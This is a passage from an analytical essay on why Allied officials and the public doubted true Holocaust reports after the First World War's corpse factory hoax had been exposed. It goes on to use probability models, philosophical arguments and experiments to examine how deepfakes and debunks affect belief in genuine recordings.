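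Koestler had spent three years lecturing to British troops, and found that he could convince them for an hour, but that within a week "the shrug of incredulity" had returned. He thought that belief comes in degrees and weakens with distance and with large numbers, so that a dog run over in the street upsets people more than three million dead in Poland. He did not blame the First World War for the troops' disbelief. If he was right, many people accepted the reports for a while and then carried on as if they had not heard them, without ever deciding that the reports were false. A poll offering a choice between "true" and "rumour" would not detect this.

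### One remembered hoax, or doubt about everything?

Debunking atrocity stories could have caused doubt in two ways. People may have remembered that the corpse factory story was a lie and distrusted anything that resembled it, in which case doubt would cluster around reports of soap and fertiliser. Or they may have absorbed the general warning of writers such as Ponsonby and Lasswell that governments at war invent atrocities, in which case doubt would extend to reports without such details, and even to ordinary war news.

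Squire, Cavendish-Bentinck and *The Christian Century* fit the first explanation well. Each compared the new reports with the horror stories of the First World War, and Cavendish-Bentinck and *The Christian Century* both mentioned the use of corpses. The historian Walter Laqueur, whom Neander quotes, also referred to the corpse factory when he wrote that "no one wanted to be misled for the second time within one generation."

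There is also evidence of general distrust, some of it older than the soap story. TIME's *PROPAGANDA*, a news item from early in the war, before the United States had joined, described Americans as reluctant to believe war news because they felt that Allied and German propaganda had fooled them in the previous war. It cited a *Fortune* magazine survey that found scepticism even about news from Washington. McKenzie likewise complained that people dismissed all reports of atrocities.

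The January 1943 poll can't settle the matter, because the soap story had spread widely by then. On 24 November 1942 Stephen Wise, the rabbi who led the American Jewish Congress, told a press conference that the Germans were making soap, fats and fertiliser from murdered Jews, and said that the State Department vouched for this. Within three days newspapers as far apart as Atlanta and Perth had printed it. Some of the Americans who told Gallup that the killing of two million Jews was a rumour may have heard the true news together with the false soap story.

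The account Vrba and Wetzler gave after their escape offers a partial test, since the summary of it that van Pelt quotes describes gas chambers and crematoria but no soap factory. Roswell McClelland, who represented the US War Refugee Board in Switzerland, spent nearly two weeks checking the account before he cabled the full summary to Washington on 6 July 1944. He staked his reputation on the report after a papal official who had interviewed both men told him that they were thoroughly convincing. The official also told him that leaders of the Jewish community in Bratislava had cross-examined the men and kept only what was certain.

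This suggests that a careful account with known witnesses could overcome the doubts people had about Sternbuch's cable. But the account also arrived almost two years later, when there was much more evidence, so leaving out any mention of soap may have made little difference. *The Christian Century* was still drawing its parallel two months after McClelland's cable.

Squire and other doubters were right about the soap. Jewish Virtual Library's *Jewish Victims of the Holocaust*, a rebuttal of Holocaust deniers, explains that the great majority of historians never accepted that the Nazis mass-produced soap from human bodies. The Nuremberg judges found only that in some instances someone had tried to make soap from the victims' fat. A reader in 1942 who rejected the soap story showed good discernment. The mistake was to let that story count heavily against reports of the murders, for which there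 was separate evidence. The reverse had happened with the Bryce Report, where true killings had made invented cruelties more believable.

Neander goes further, writing that the soap story undoubtedly undermined the news from Poland and delayed action that might have saved many lives. The documents support the claim that it undermined the news, but only for a handful of influential readers. They do not show that anyone held back a ready rescue plan because of the story. Neander also warns against condemning the decision makers with hindsight, since they remembered being deceived and could not easily separate the true parts of a report from the false.

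Van Pelt rejects the comparison with the First World War. He argues that Churchill and Roosevelt did not need atrocity propaganda, and that any attempt to repeat the corpse factory story would have met with mockery. This is a good answer to the people he was addressing, who claim that Allied propagandists made up the gas chambers. But it is a doubtful account of what the public would believe. Newspapers on three continents printed Wise's announcement about soap, even if it met with mockery.

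### Disbelief that did not need the First World War

Some people who did not suspect the witness of lying still could not take in what they heard. In the summer of 1943, Karski told Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the United States Supreme Court, what he had seen in Poland. Frankfurter replied that he did not believe him. When Karski objected, Frankfurter explained that he was not calling Karski a liar but found the account too horrible to believe. Janda links this to the historian Yehuda Bauer's distinction between doubting whether information is correct and being unable to absorb what it means. A reputation for honesty or a more careful report would have removed only the first obstacle.

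The same difficulty continued after the war. Michael Musmanno, an American judge who tried SS officials at Nuremberg, wrote in 1948, after 194 sessions of the trial, that "one instinctively refuses to believe" in the murder of six million people. This kind of disbelief is also consistent with the guesses of November 1944, when most people accepted that the Germans were murderers but guessed a small fraction of the true death toll. People who thought the reports were entirely propaganda would have had no reason to accept the murders at all, although people who expected governments to exaggerate might have accepted them and guessed a lower number.

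German secrecy explains much of what looks like disbelief. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Combating Holocaust Denial* describes how officials gave most killing orders orally, wrote of "resettlement to the East" when they meant deportation to killing centres, and had prisoners dig up mass graves and burn the bodies. In June 1944 the SS planted gardens and opened cafés in the Theresienstadt ghetto for a six-hour visit by a Red Cross commission. Deportations from the ghetto, mostly to Auschwitz, resumed after the visit.

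Van Pelt shows how thoroughly Auschwitz in particular confused people who were trying to understand it. British codebreakers read the camp's radio messages to Berlin from the spring of 1942 until February 1943. The messages for August 1942 recorded the deaths of 8,354 prisoners, about a hundred times as many as at Buchenwald, but they mentioned only disease, shootings and hangings, not gas. The SS counted only registered prisoners, which excluded the people it gassed on arrival. No map showed the name "Birkenau", which the Germans had given to the part of the camp where most of the gassing took place.

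Richard Lichtheim, the Jewish Agency's representative in Geneva, had followed the deportations closely and had no wish to excuse the Germans, but until June 1944 he assumed that they were sending Jews to Auschwitz to work in the factories of Upper Silesia. His mistake had nothing to do with memories of Allied propaganda. An American edition of an underground report, published in March 1944 with the endorsement of the government's Office of War Information, added to the confusion by describing the camp as it had been two years earlier, chiefly a place where Poles died.

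Secrecy also affects how to interpret the reporters' visit to Babi Yar, the ravine outside Kyiv where the Germans had shot tens of thousands of Jews. In the summer of 1943 the Germans opened the graves and burned the bodies. When Soviet officials took foreign reporters there that autumn, the reporters saw a cleared site and heard from a Soviet guide what had been there. Some remained unconvinced, and Lipstadt concludes that not even the remains of an atrocity could overcome strong resistance to belief. But withholding judgement in those circumstances is closer to scepticism than to cynicism, although the wider evidence was by then abundant.

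Prejudice against Jews gave some people another reason to doubt the reports. In August 1943 Roger Allen, a Foreign Office official who worked closely with Cavendish-Bentinck, questioned reports of gas chambers because they "tended to come from Jewish sources". He also wrote that he could not see what advantage a gas chamber had over a machine gun. Neither objection depends on the corpse factory story, and the first would rule out most surviving witnesses to any crime against Jews. According to Lipstadt, American editors often dismissed victims' accounts as prejudiced or exaggerated even when independent witnesses corroborated one another.

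### Inside pages and official silence

Newspaper readers judge how important and certain a story is partly by where it appears in the paper. Lipstadt argues that editors strengthened, and possibly created, the public's doubts by printing short reports of the killings far from the front page. In the summer of 1942, the *Chicago Tribune* put the killing of 258 Jews in Berlin on its front page. Two days later it gave nine lines on page six to a report that the Germans had killed 25,000 Jews in Latvia. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the editors did not trust the second report.

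The *New York Times* has attracted the most criticism. Laurel Leff, in *Buried by the Times* (2005), counted 1,186 wartime stories in the paper about the fate of Europe's Jews, 26 of them on the front page. Janda, who compared the paper with *The Times* of London, objects to the word "buried". She found that both papers sometimes printed such news near the front and at length, and that war news crowded out much else because readers wanted to know about relatives who were fighting. Her point about editors' motives is fair, but a casual reader could hardly have learned from 26 front-page stories in six years of war that Germany was trying to kill every Jew in Europe.

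Story placement and memories of the last war overlap as explanations more than they first appear to. Janda supports the view that editors were cautious partly because they remembered false atrocity stories. If so, the earlier debunking may have affected even readers who had never heard of the corpse factory, by leading an editor to move a report to page six. Editors and publishers also had other motives. Arthur Hays Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, did not want people to regard it as a Jewish newspaper.

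Some editors who had lived through the exposures of the 1920s did not doubt the reports. According to Lipstadt, *The New Republic* and other liberal publications gave the killings prominence, and so did the conservative Hearst newspapers, which campaigned for a rescue of European Jews. What editors believed therefore depended on politics, sympathy for the victims and, in William Randolph Hearst's case, perhaps a wish to embarrass the British, as well as on memory of the last war.

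The British government influenced what newspapers left out. Fleming quotes a Ministry of Information planning document from July 1941 that advised using atrocity news "very sparing[ly]", only about "indisputably innocent people", and without referring to Jews. Officials feared that stories about Jews would increase antisemitism at home. They also feared that the public would demand rescue, refuge and retaliation, which might divert resources from winning the war. Finally, they feared that attention to Jewish suffering would make Palestine harder to govern.

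The ministry relaxed this policy after the Bund's report in 1942, but Fleming finds that reporting became harder again after the declaration in December. On 21 March 1944 the Polish government announced that the Germans had gassed more than half a million people at Auschwitz, most of them Jews, and the major British newspapers ignored the announcement. Fleming argues that leading officials and journalists had plenty of information but passed over it because it did not fit Britain's preferred account of the war. They were not silent out of disbelief, but readers who saw nothing about Auschwitz in their newspaper would have had little reason to believe the killings were happening.

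British broadcasts to Germany support Fleming's view that officials accepted the reports. *The representation of the Holocaust in the British propaganda*, a study of the BBC German Service and the government departments behind it, found that Britain regularly told Germans about the treatment of Jews, though too rarely for the scale of the crime. If the government had considered the reports another corpse factory story, it would have been strange to risk broadcasting them to listeners who might know they were false.

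This makes Cavendish-Bentinck's minute harder to interpret. He may have doubted the gas chambers because he remembered 1917, or he may have found that memory convenient, as an official in a government that had other reasons to say little about the Jews. Eden removed the references to the murder of Jews from his report to colleagues on Karski's visit, according to Jewish Virtual Library, and would not let Karski see Churchill. Eden could have done both even if he believed Karski.

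### Whether belief would have brought action

Doubt delayed belief among Allied leaders but did not prevent it. The Allied declaration came less than seven months after the Bund's report arrived. Some officials and magazines continued to doubt the existence of the gas chambers into 1944. By the end of that year, the American public widely believed the reports, except for the numbers killed. But the killing was so fast that even a few months' delay mattered. The Germans sent most of Warsaw's Jews to Treblinka in the summer of 1942, while Western officials were still assessing the first reports.

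People who did not doubt the news from Germany were not necessarily willing to help. Greene and Newport describe two Gallup polls from November 1938, just after Kristallnacht, the nationwide attack on German Jews. Ninety-four per cent of Americans disapproved of the Nazi treatment of Jews, but 72 per cent opposed letting more Jewish exiles into the country. Two months later, 67 per cent opposed a bill to admit refugee children. Unemployment was around 20 per cent, and earlier in 1938, 54 per cent of Americans had said that the persecution of Europe's Jews was partly the Jews' own fault.

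In 1938 the persecution had not yet become mass murder, and Americans might have answered differently had they known it would. Later events in Britain are more relevant. Hansard (1943), the official record of parliament, records that in March 1943 the MP Eleanor Rathbone asked Eden why the governments were planning only a "preliminary exploration" of rescue when the matter was urgent. She and Eden both accepted that the Germans were murdering Jews, but they disagreed about what to do.

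A similar problem arose in August 1944, when Hungary's ruler, Admiral Horthy, offered to let some Jews leave. Eden's War Cabinet memorandum, *Hungarian Offer to Allow Jews to Leave Hungary* (1944), records the condition that Britain and the United States find somewhere for them to go, which further proof of the killings could not have met.

Lipstadt believes that better reporting would have led Americans to pressure their government, and that the United States could have saved thousands and perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. *Reporting the Holocaust*, a review in the magazine Commentary, objects that she offers little evidence that newspapers could have changed policy in wartime. Fleming's findings give Lipstadt some support, since British officials restricted the news partly because they expected it to produce demands for rescue. Their expectation does not show whether the government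 would have given in to those demands.

### The camp visits of 1945

General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in western Europe, expected people to doubt what his soldiers were finding. In April 1945 he toured Ohrdruf, one of the first camps American troops reached, and said he wanted every American unit not in the front line to see it. He then asked Washington to send members of Congress and leading editors, so that people at home would not have to rely on the army's word.

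Eisenhower had reason to worry that Americans would not believe reports of the camps. In 1944, when Edgar Snow described a Nazi death camp in Poland for *The Saturday Evening Post*, some readers were angry that the magazine had printed "such propaganda". According to the *Post*'s *Answering the Holocaust Deniers*, many Americans suspected the government of inventing such stories to sell war bonds. At Eisenhower's invitation, the magazine's editor, Ben Hibbs, walked through Dachau four days after its guards had fled. When people at home asked him whether the camps were as bad as the newspapers said, he told them they were worse.

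The visitors included publishers and editors from the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *Reader's Digest* and the Hearst papers, and Lipstadt writes that their doubts about the atrocity reports disappeared. *The Christian Century*, which had compared Majdanek to the corpse factory the previous September, now cited the many "honorable, competent observers" who had seen the camps. It called the news "well-nigh incredible" but conceded that "it happened". The magazine's editors had been sceptics by the definition used here, because although they were too slow to believe, they changed their minds when the evidence improved.

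This evidence was more persuasive than Sternbuch's cable or Karski's testimony, partly because the visitors saw bodies and starving survivors for themselves. They also came from rival newspapers with different politics, and readers already knew them. None had anything obvious to gain from a false report, whereas people had objected to testimony from Jews, Poles and governments on the grounds that they did. Eisenhower was relying on the visitors' independence when he described them to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, as "disinterested witnesses".

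The visitors believed what they saw, but Lipstadt found that few journalists recognised the camps as part of a programme to wipe out the Jews. The visitors went to Buchenwald, Bergen-Belsen and Dachau, where prisoners had died in huge numbers of starvation, disease and violence, and not to Treblinka or Auschwitz, where the Germans had killed most Jews within hours of their arrival. Joseph Pulitzer, the publisher of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, told Missouri's legislature that the camps had been full of political prisoners, including "Jews, Poles, and Russians".

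The visits also could not continue for long. In early May Eisenhower told Marshall that if the witnesses so far had not convinced America, bringing more would be almost hopeless. On 9 May General Omar Bradley reported that troops had cleaned up Buchenwald, cared for the sick and buried the dead. As a result, he said, little evidence of the atrocities remained, and many visitors now felt "quite skeptical" about earlier conditions there. He recommended ending the tours. Visitors in the second week of May could therefore leave with more doubts about the same atrocities than visitors in April had.

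### What one case can establish

Cavendish-Bentinck's minute and the *Christian Century* article show that exposing a false story can make even well-informed people with a great deal at stake doubt a true one many years later. They don't establish how much of the disbelief came from this spillover, because the same people also had their own prejudices and faced German secrecy, a crime without precedent and sparse newspaper coverage.

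The reasons people give for disbelief also don't always show what caused it. People who find a report unbearable, or who would rather not act on it, may cite the false atrocity stories of the First World War because they are a respectable excuse. Frankfurter was unusual in admitting that the problem was with himself, not the evidence. If he had cited the stories about Belgian babies instead, historians would probably attribute his disbelief to the propaganda of 1914.

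The closest comparison group may be people who were too young to remember the corpse factory story. Gallup's respondents in January 1943 ranged from young adults who were small children in 1925 to people who had read the original story in the newspapers. If memory of the hoax caused much of the disbelief, the older group should have called the killings a rumour more often. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because many of the youngest adults had learned at school, from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis and its imitators, to be wary of this kind of appeal.

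## Theory: when exposing fakes should lower belief in true evidence

The officials and editors who doubted the reports from Poland knew that a famous atrocity story had turned out to be false, so some of their doubt was reasonable. The surviving documents don't show how much, but a probability model can give an answer for a simplified case. It calculates how strongly a person should believe a claim after seeing evidence for it, depending on how often such evidence is fake.

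### A model of one clip

Take again the mayor accused of accepting a bribe. Before any video appears, a resident thinks the accusation is as likely to be true as false, which is a prior probability of 50 per cent. If the mayor took the bribe, a genuine clip of it appears with probability 0.6, since nobody may have been filming. If the mayor is innocent, a fake clip appears with probability f. The resident can't tell the two apart by looking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

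P(bribe | clip) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × f) = 0.6 / (0.6 + f)

Of 1,000 such accusations, 500 are true and produce 300 genuine clips. If f is 0.02, the 500 false accusations produce 10 fakes, so 300 of the 310 clips are genuine and the resident should be 97 per cent sure of the bribe. If f is 0.30, there are 150 fakes and the resident should be 67 per cent sure. If f is 0.60, there are as many fakes as genuine clips, and the resident should be 50 per cent sure, the same as before watching.

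The number f is the chance that somebody would have made and spread a convincing fake of this event if the event had not happened, not the share of all online video that is fake. That chance may be high if the event involves a mayor in a close election, and almost zero if it is a traffic accident on a side street. A general warning that fakes are common does little to help people distinguish these cases.

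### What fact-checkers change

Suppose fact-checkers examine the clips and take down 80 per cent of the fakes. With f at 0.30, 30 fakes remain alongside the 300 genuine clips, and belief in a surviving clip should rise from 67 to 91 per cent. If the checkers also wrongly take down a tenth of the genuine clips, belief should still rise to 90 per cent.

| Chance of a fake if the event did not happen (f) | Checking | Genuine clips left | Fakes left | Warranted belief after seeing a clip |
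|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | None | 300 | 10 | 97% |
| 0.30 | None | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| 0.60 | None | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 0.30 | Removes 80% of fakes | 300 | 30 | 91% |
| 0.30 | Also removes 10% of genuine clips | 270 | 30 | 90% |

The wrongful removals hardly affect the remaining clips, but they matter a great deal to the people whose evidence is removed. Of the 150 clips the checkers remove, 30 are genuine, so a rejected clip still has a one in five chance of being real.

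Belief recovers only if the resident knows about the checking and trusts it. Someone who has heard that fakes are common but thinks the checkers are useless or partisan should stay at 67 per cent, however good the checkers are. Exposing fakes therefore lowers belief in the remaining evidence when people learn only that fakes are common, but can restore it when they also trust the checking.

A single debunk can justify either lower or higher belief in the mayor's clip. Suppose the resident thinks f is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.30, so belief in the clip should be 79 per cent. The resident then learns that a video supporting some other, false accusation was fake. Such a fake is 15 times as likely if f is 0.30 as if it is 0.02, so the resident should now be 94 per cent sure that fakes are common, and belief in the mayor's clip should fall to 68 per cent. But if the resident also concludes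 from the debunk that checkers catch 80 per cent of fakes and have passed the mayor's clip, belief should rise to 91 per cent. A newspaper that reports the debunk without explaining how checkers found the fake or what else they checked encourages readers to conclude only that fakes are common.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, developed a similar model for political recordings, with automated detectors in place of fact-checkers. In their model, three recordings in ten are synthetic and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. A viewer should be 88 per cent sure that a recording is genuine if it passes a detector that catches 70 per cent of fakes, and 96 per cent sure if the detector catches 90 per cent.

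Their model also includes provenance, a signed record of a file's origin that forgers cannot imitate. If nine in ten genuine recordings carry one, viewers can be certain of those, but their confidence in an unsigned recording that passes the better detector falls from 96 to 69 per cent, because a missing signature makes a fake more likely. Darapaneni and colleagues regard this as the way provenance is supposed to work, because it gives everyone a reason to sign. Even so, a witness whose phone is too old to sign recordings would find it harder to be believed.

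### Warranted doubt and cynicism

A resident who is 67 per cent sure of the bribe when f is 0.30 has as much doubt as the evidence warrants. If f is really 0.02, 67 per cent is too low. An alarming general warning may have caused the error, and accurate information about the number of fakes could correct it. A cynic would stay at 50 per cent in both situations, even after the checkers had done their work.

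Stronger evidence should therefore distinguish sceptics from cynics. With f at 0.30, a second clip from an unconnected bystander should raise belief from 67 to 80 per cent, and a third to 89 per cent. These figures assume that someone who faked one clip would find it no easier to supply the others. If one person could easily have made all three, the extra clips add very little, so ignoring them is not cynical.

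Prior beliefs also matter more when fakes are common. Suppose that before seeing the clip, an opponent of the mayor is 90 per cent sure of the bribe and a supporter is 10 per cent sure. If f is 0.02, the clip should raise the opponent's belief to over 99 per cent and the supporter's to 77 per cent, so both should think the mayor is probably guilty. If f is 0.30, it should raise them only to 95 and 18 per cent. Chesney and Citron expected people to use deepfakes as an excuse to reject what they already disliked. In the model, people with opposite politics end up disagreeing about the same clip even if both reason perfectly and neither wants an excuse.

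### How much information a video carries

The philosopher Don Fallis made the general argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), using fellow philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information. On this account, a signal carries information about an event by changing the event's probability, and a bigger change means more information. One measure, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. The mayor's clip carries 0.95 bits in favour of the bribe when f is 0.02, 0.42 bits when f is 0.30, and none when f is 0.6. The genuine clip is the same in all three cases, but it loses value as evidence as f rises because other people could have made a fake one.

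According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trust video partly because it used to be slow and expensive to fake. Losing that trust matters because, as Fallis points out in *Seeing is not believing*, people can't be everywhere at once and don't have time to verify everything, and video is often the next best thing to having been there.

*Real Fakes*, a philosophical paper on online misinformation, argues that fakes can undermine warrant, which is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. People can lose warrant even if they go on believing what they see. A resident who is still 97 per cent sure of the bribe after f has risen to 0.30 is right about the mayor, but more by luck than before. An experiment that counts how many true clips people accept would not detect this loss.

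*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) compares photographs and videos with the signals animals send one another. It accepts that deepfakes may increase the number of false positives, but argues that the threat might still be negligible. The model allows for this, since if f rises from 0.02 to 0.05, belief in the clip should fall only from 97 to 92 per cent. The dispute is therefore largely about how many convincing fakes there will be, which logic alone can't settle.

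### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the greatest danger of deepfakes is their effect on ordinary testimony, the things people tell one another. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, which they support in two ways. They can correct a false statement after the fact, as when a tape from June 1972 showed that President Nixon's denials about the Watergate cover-up were false. They also discourage false statements in advance, because anyone describing a public event knows that a camera may have recorded it. Rini considers this deterrent effect more important.

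She argues that recordings can play this part because they give viewers something close to perception. A painting of a temple is only as reliable as the painter's skill and honesty, whereas a photograph can show things its maker didn't notice or wanted to hide. If people come to think of video as they do of painting, a recording becomes testimony, no better than its source's reputation, and it can no longer settle a dispute between witnesses.

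Rini expects this to happen through a series of public disputes that she calls backstop crises. For example, a politician says something disgraceful on a live video call, and the politician's staff insist that an actor using a deepfake tool was impersonating their boss. Experts argue for weeks about lip movements and blinking, and the public divides along party lines. Whoever is right, everyone has seen that a seemingly decisive recording can be disputed, and they will wonder whether the next one is real. Eventually, people stop worrying that a recording might catch them in a lie, because they can always call it a deepfake.

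Rini answers the objection that photo-editing software caused no such collapse by arguing that video has supported trust in photographs. When a photograph looks suspicious, people can ask for footage of the same moment, but they have nothing similar to check suspicious footage against. She also expects machine learning to let fakers respond quickly when challenged. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing partly because nobody could have faked them so quickly.

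Rini describes her claims as "speculative and somewhat vague", and tried to look five or ten years ahead. Her point about speed has held up well, since anyone can now generate a realistic clip in minutes. The predicted decline in honesty is much harder to test. Researchers would have to measure how often people lie about public events when they expect no recording to contradict them, and compare that with how often they lied before deepfakes.

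### Trust in the people behind the camera

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings have always depended on trust in other people. A viewer relies on the people who film, edit and publish a video, just as someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, and on the standards they follow. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who said that trust in photography survived digital editing because, where photographs serve as evidence, manipulation is "unprofessional, and is punished". On this view, deepfakes make video less reliable, as Fallis argued, but do not turn it into a different kind of evidence, as Rini feared they would.

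Faked photographs are almost as old as photography. In the 1860s William Mumler used multiple exposures to make portraits with ghosts in them, and after his trial in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again. Two years later Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris revolutionaries onto actors to illustrate their alleged crimes. Filmmakers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898 with toy boats. In the 1880s American journalists used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colour to a story. By the late 1890s they used it as an insult, and press photographers later adopted the same standard against faking. Photographs became more trustworthy because a profession began to punish cheating, even though cheating had not become difficult.

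In the model, f depends on the source. It may be 0.02 for a newspaper photographer who would lose their job over a fake, and 0.30 for an anonymous account. A resident who learns that deepfakes have improved should doubt the anonymous clip more but hardly change their mind about the newspaper's. Their doubt is excessive if it increases equally for both.

Habgood-Coote also argued that most deepfakes looked poor and took considerable skill to make. That was fair in 2022, but when Shykula and colleagues tested students on fakes from recent generators, the students recognised barely half of them. The argument about social practice does not depend on that claim. It also has some support from the camp visits of 1945, which convinced doubters partly because the visitors were well known and independent.

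Relying on trusted sources disadvantages bystanders with no profession or reputation behind them, who make many important recordings. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the United States let the victims confront a public that had not believed them. If viewers again judge evidence mainly by who supplies it, such people have the most to lose, as Jewish witnesses did in the 1940s.

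### The incentive to deny

So far the mayor has said nothing. Suppose there are no fact-checkers and f is 0.30, so that 450 mayors face a clip, 300 of them guilty and 150 innocent. Every innocent mayor says the clip is fake. If false denials are risky and only one in five guilty mayors makes one, 60 guilty mayors also deny that their clips are real. Residents who hear a denial should then be only 29 per cent sure that the mayor took the bribe, so denying the clip helps an innocent mayor a great deal.

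If lying carries no risk, all 300 guilty mayors deny the charge too. Guilty and innocent mayors now respond the same way, so a denial should leave residents 67 per cent sure of the bribe. Innocent mayors lose most, because their denials used to lower that belief to 29 per cent. The guilty mayors who used to keep quiet gain, because only guilty mayors did so and their silence revealed their guilt. The dividend also depends on how common residents think fakes are. If they believe f is 0.02, they should remain 97 per cent sure of the bribe even when every mayor claims the evidence is a deepfake.

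Germany truthfully denied the corpse factory story in 1917, but the denial did little to convince people because Germany had also denied the real killings in Belgium.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender, whether they are true or false. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) contrasts the basic cheap-talk models, in which the listener also cannot detect lies, with a model by the economist Navin Kartik, in which lying carries a penalty and the amount of deception depends on that penalty. The paper then adds a detector that sometimes gives the listener evidence of a lie.

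Price and detection work together. Suppose a successful false denial is worth G to the mayor, exposure costs L, and the chance of exposure is q. Denying then pays whenever

(1 − q) × G > q × L

If only one false denial in ten is exposed, the loss must be more than nine times the gain to deter a guilty mayor. If half are exposed, the loss need only exceed the gain. Quick, credible checks of denials would therefore help innocent people as well as catch guilty ones, because people would again have reason to believe an honest denial.

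Exposure may do a politician little harm, however, if the denial was not meant to convince everyone. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, tested the idea in survey experiments. It suggests that a false claim of misinformation can help a politician either by making the facts seem uncertain or by rallying core supporters against an apparent attack. Supporters can rally without anyone changing their estimate of the facts, so the probability model does not include this effect.

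Denials can also help defendants in court. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, considers a commander who claims that the voice giving an unlawful order in a video is cloned. The claim may delay the trial, force the parties into a costly dispute between experts and reduce the weight the judges give to the video. It also gives the commander's allies something to say in public. All of this could happen even if the judges eventually accept the recording.

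Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* warns that innocent politicians may also find it hard to rebut an actual deepfake if video is as persuasive as it seems. This concern is about too much trust in video, rather than too much doubt. If the public trusted video completely, liars could not gain by calling real footage fake, but victims of fakes would be unable to defend themselves.

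### When reliable sources gain value

An increase in fakes may affect news organisations differently. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the best outlets gain from it. The opposing fear is that readers who can't tell true from false will stop paying for either, and that careful reporting will go out of business because it costs more to produce.

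In their model, readers want accurate news, and each outlet's reports contain some error. Generative AI adds to every outlet's error, but a trustworthy outlet can keep out some of the added error, for example by checking pictures before it prints them. Suppose a careful newspaper starts with an error of 1 and a careless website with an error of 2, and AI adds 2 to each. Without any defence, they end up at 3 and 4, so the newspaper's error rises from half the website's to three-quarters of it. If the newspaper keeps out three-quarters of the added error, it ends up at 1.5 and the website at 4. Readers should then trust the newspaper a little less than before, because its reports are less accurate, but they have more reason to choose it over the website.

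Campante and colleagues extend the model to let outlets decide how much to spend on protection and what to charge. Rising misinformation generally leads outlets to spend more, and trustworthy ones can raise their prices and still sell more. Their field experiment with a German newspaper fits the basic prediction. If they are right, surveys could show falling trust in a newspaper even as its readers came to depend on it more.

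The prediction holds only if readers know which outlets are accurate. Those who wrongly believe a partisan website is accurate will turn to it for the same reasons others turn to a good newspaper. Higher prices could also leave people who can't afford a subscription with the sources that have deteriorated most.

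## Experiments on fakes, debunks and general warnings

In the model of the mayor's clip, a general warning should lower belief in genuine recordings, while a debunk may lower or raise it, depending on what people conclude about the checkers. Experiments can show whether people respond this way, because researchers choose at random who sees a fake, a debunk or a warning and compare the groups.

Most of these experiments used written headlines or claims rather than video, but they are still relevant because people have reacted to false video much as they have to other false reports. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, deepfakes of invented scandals convinced more than 40% of a representative American sample, and equivalent text headlines and audio recordings were just as convincing. An early version of that work came out in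 January 2021, so the comparison may not hold for today's more realistic video.

### Meeting a fake

In April 2018 BuzzFeed published a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump an insulting name. The comedian Jordan Peele then appears on screen and reveals that he is supplying the voice. In an experiment published in 2020, British researchers showed versions of the video to 2,005 people. One group saw a four-second clip of the insult, a second saw the first 26 seconds, without the reveal, and a third saw the whole video, including the reveal and a closing warning about deepfakes. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

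Between 15% and 17% of each group wrongly said yes. But 35% of those who saw the shortest clip and 37% of those who saw the 26-second clip said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. Without an explanation, the fake made more people unsure but did not deceive more of them.

The researchers also concluded that this uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media, but the evidence for that is weaker. Average trust was almost the same in all three groups, and the effect appears only in an indirect calculation. The unexplained clips made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and unsure people scored 0.175 of a point lower on trust. Multiplying the two gives a drop of 0.015 of a point. The researchers assigned only the clips at random, so something other than uncertainty could explain why unsure people had lower trust, even after adjusting for how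 much they trusted such news beforehand.

This experiment compared people who saw only a deepfake with people who saw a deepfake followed by a debunk and a general warning. Those who got the debunk and warning were less confused about Obama and did not trust social media news any less. Because nobody watched an ordinary genuine video, the experiment can't show how seeing a deepfake compares with not seeing one.

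Visible flaws can also make a video less believable. In *Is Seeing Believing*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments between May and September 2023, with 1,053 American adults in the final analysis. Participants watched an actor explain how viruses work. Some saw a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both, and others saw the genuine recording with a faint double image laid over it. Both the flaws left by the deepfake software and the double image lowered the video's credibility, but viewers still learned about as much.

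The double image matters more for true evidence, since nobody had faked that recording but viewers still found it less credible because it looked wrong. Blurred or badly compressed phone footage might also lose credibility, though the researchers did not test this. The software that made their deepfake face worked at only 256 by 256 pixels. Newer generators leave fewer visible flaws, so doubt about a clip may now depend less on how it looks and more on what people have heard about deepfakes.

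### Learning that a particular item was fake

*After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2024) tested whether people who believe a recording and then discover it was fake find audiovisual media less credible. The 951 participants in Germany received either genuine or deepfaked material as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and rated the credibility of audiovisual media before and after the reveal. Credibility fell in all three formats among those who had received a deepfake, but not among those who had received genuine material. The experiment also affected participants' confidence in their own ability to tell real from fake, even if they had received only genuine material.

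This is the closest laboratory parallel to the exposure of the corpse factory story in 1925. But Weikmann and colleagues measured people's opinion of a kind of media, and someone who has just been fooled may be right to think less of it. To test whether the reveal made people reject true evidence, researchers would have to show them genuine recordings afterwards and count how many people believed the recordings.

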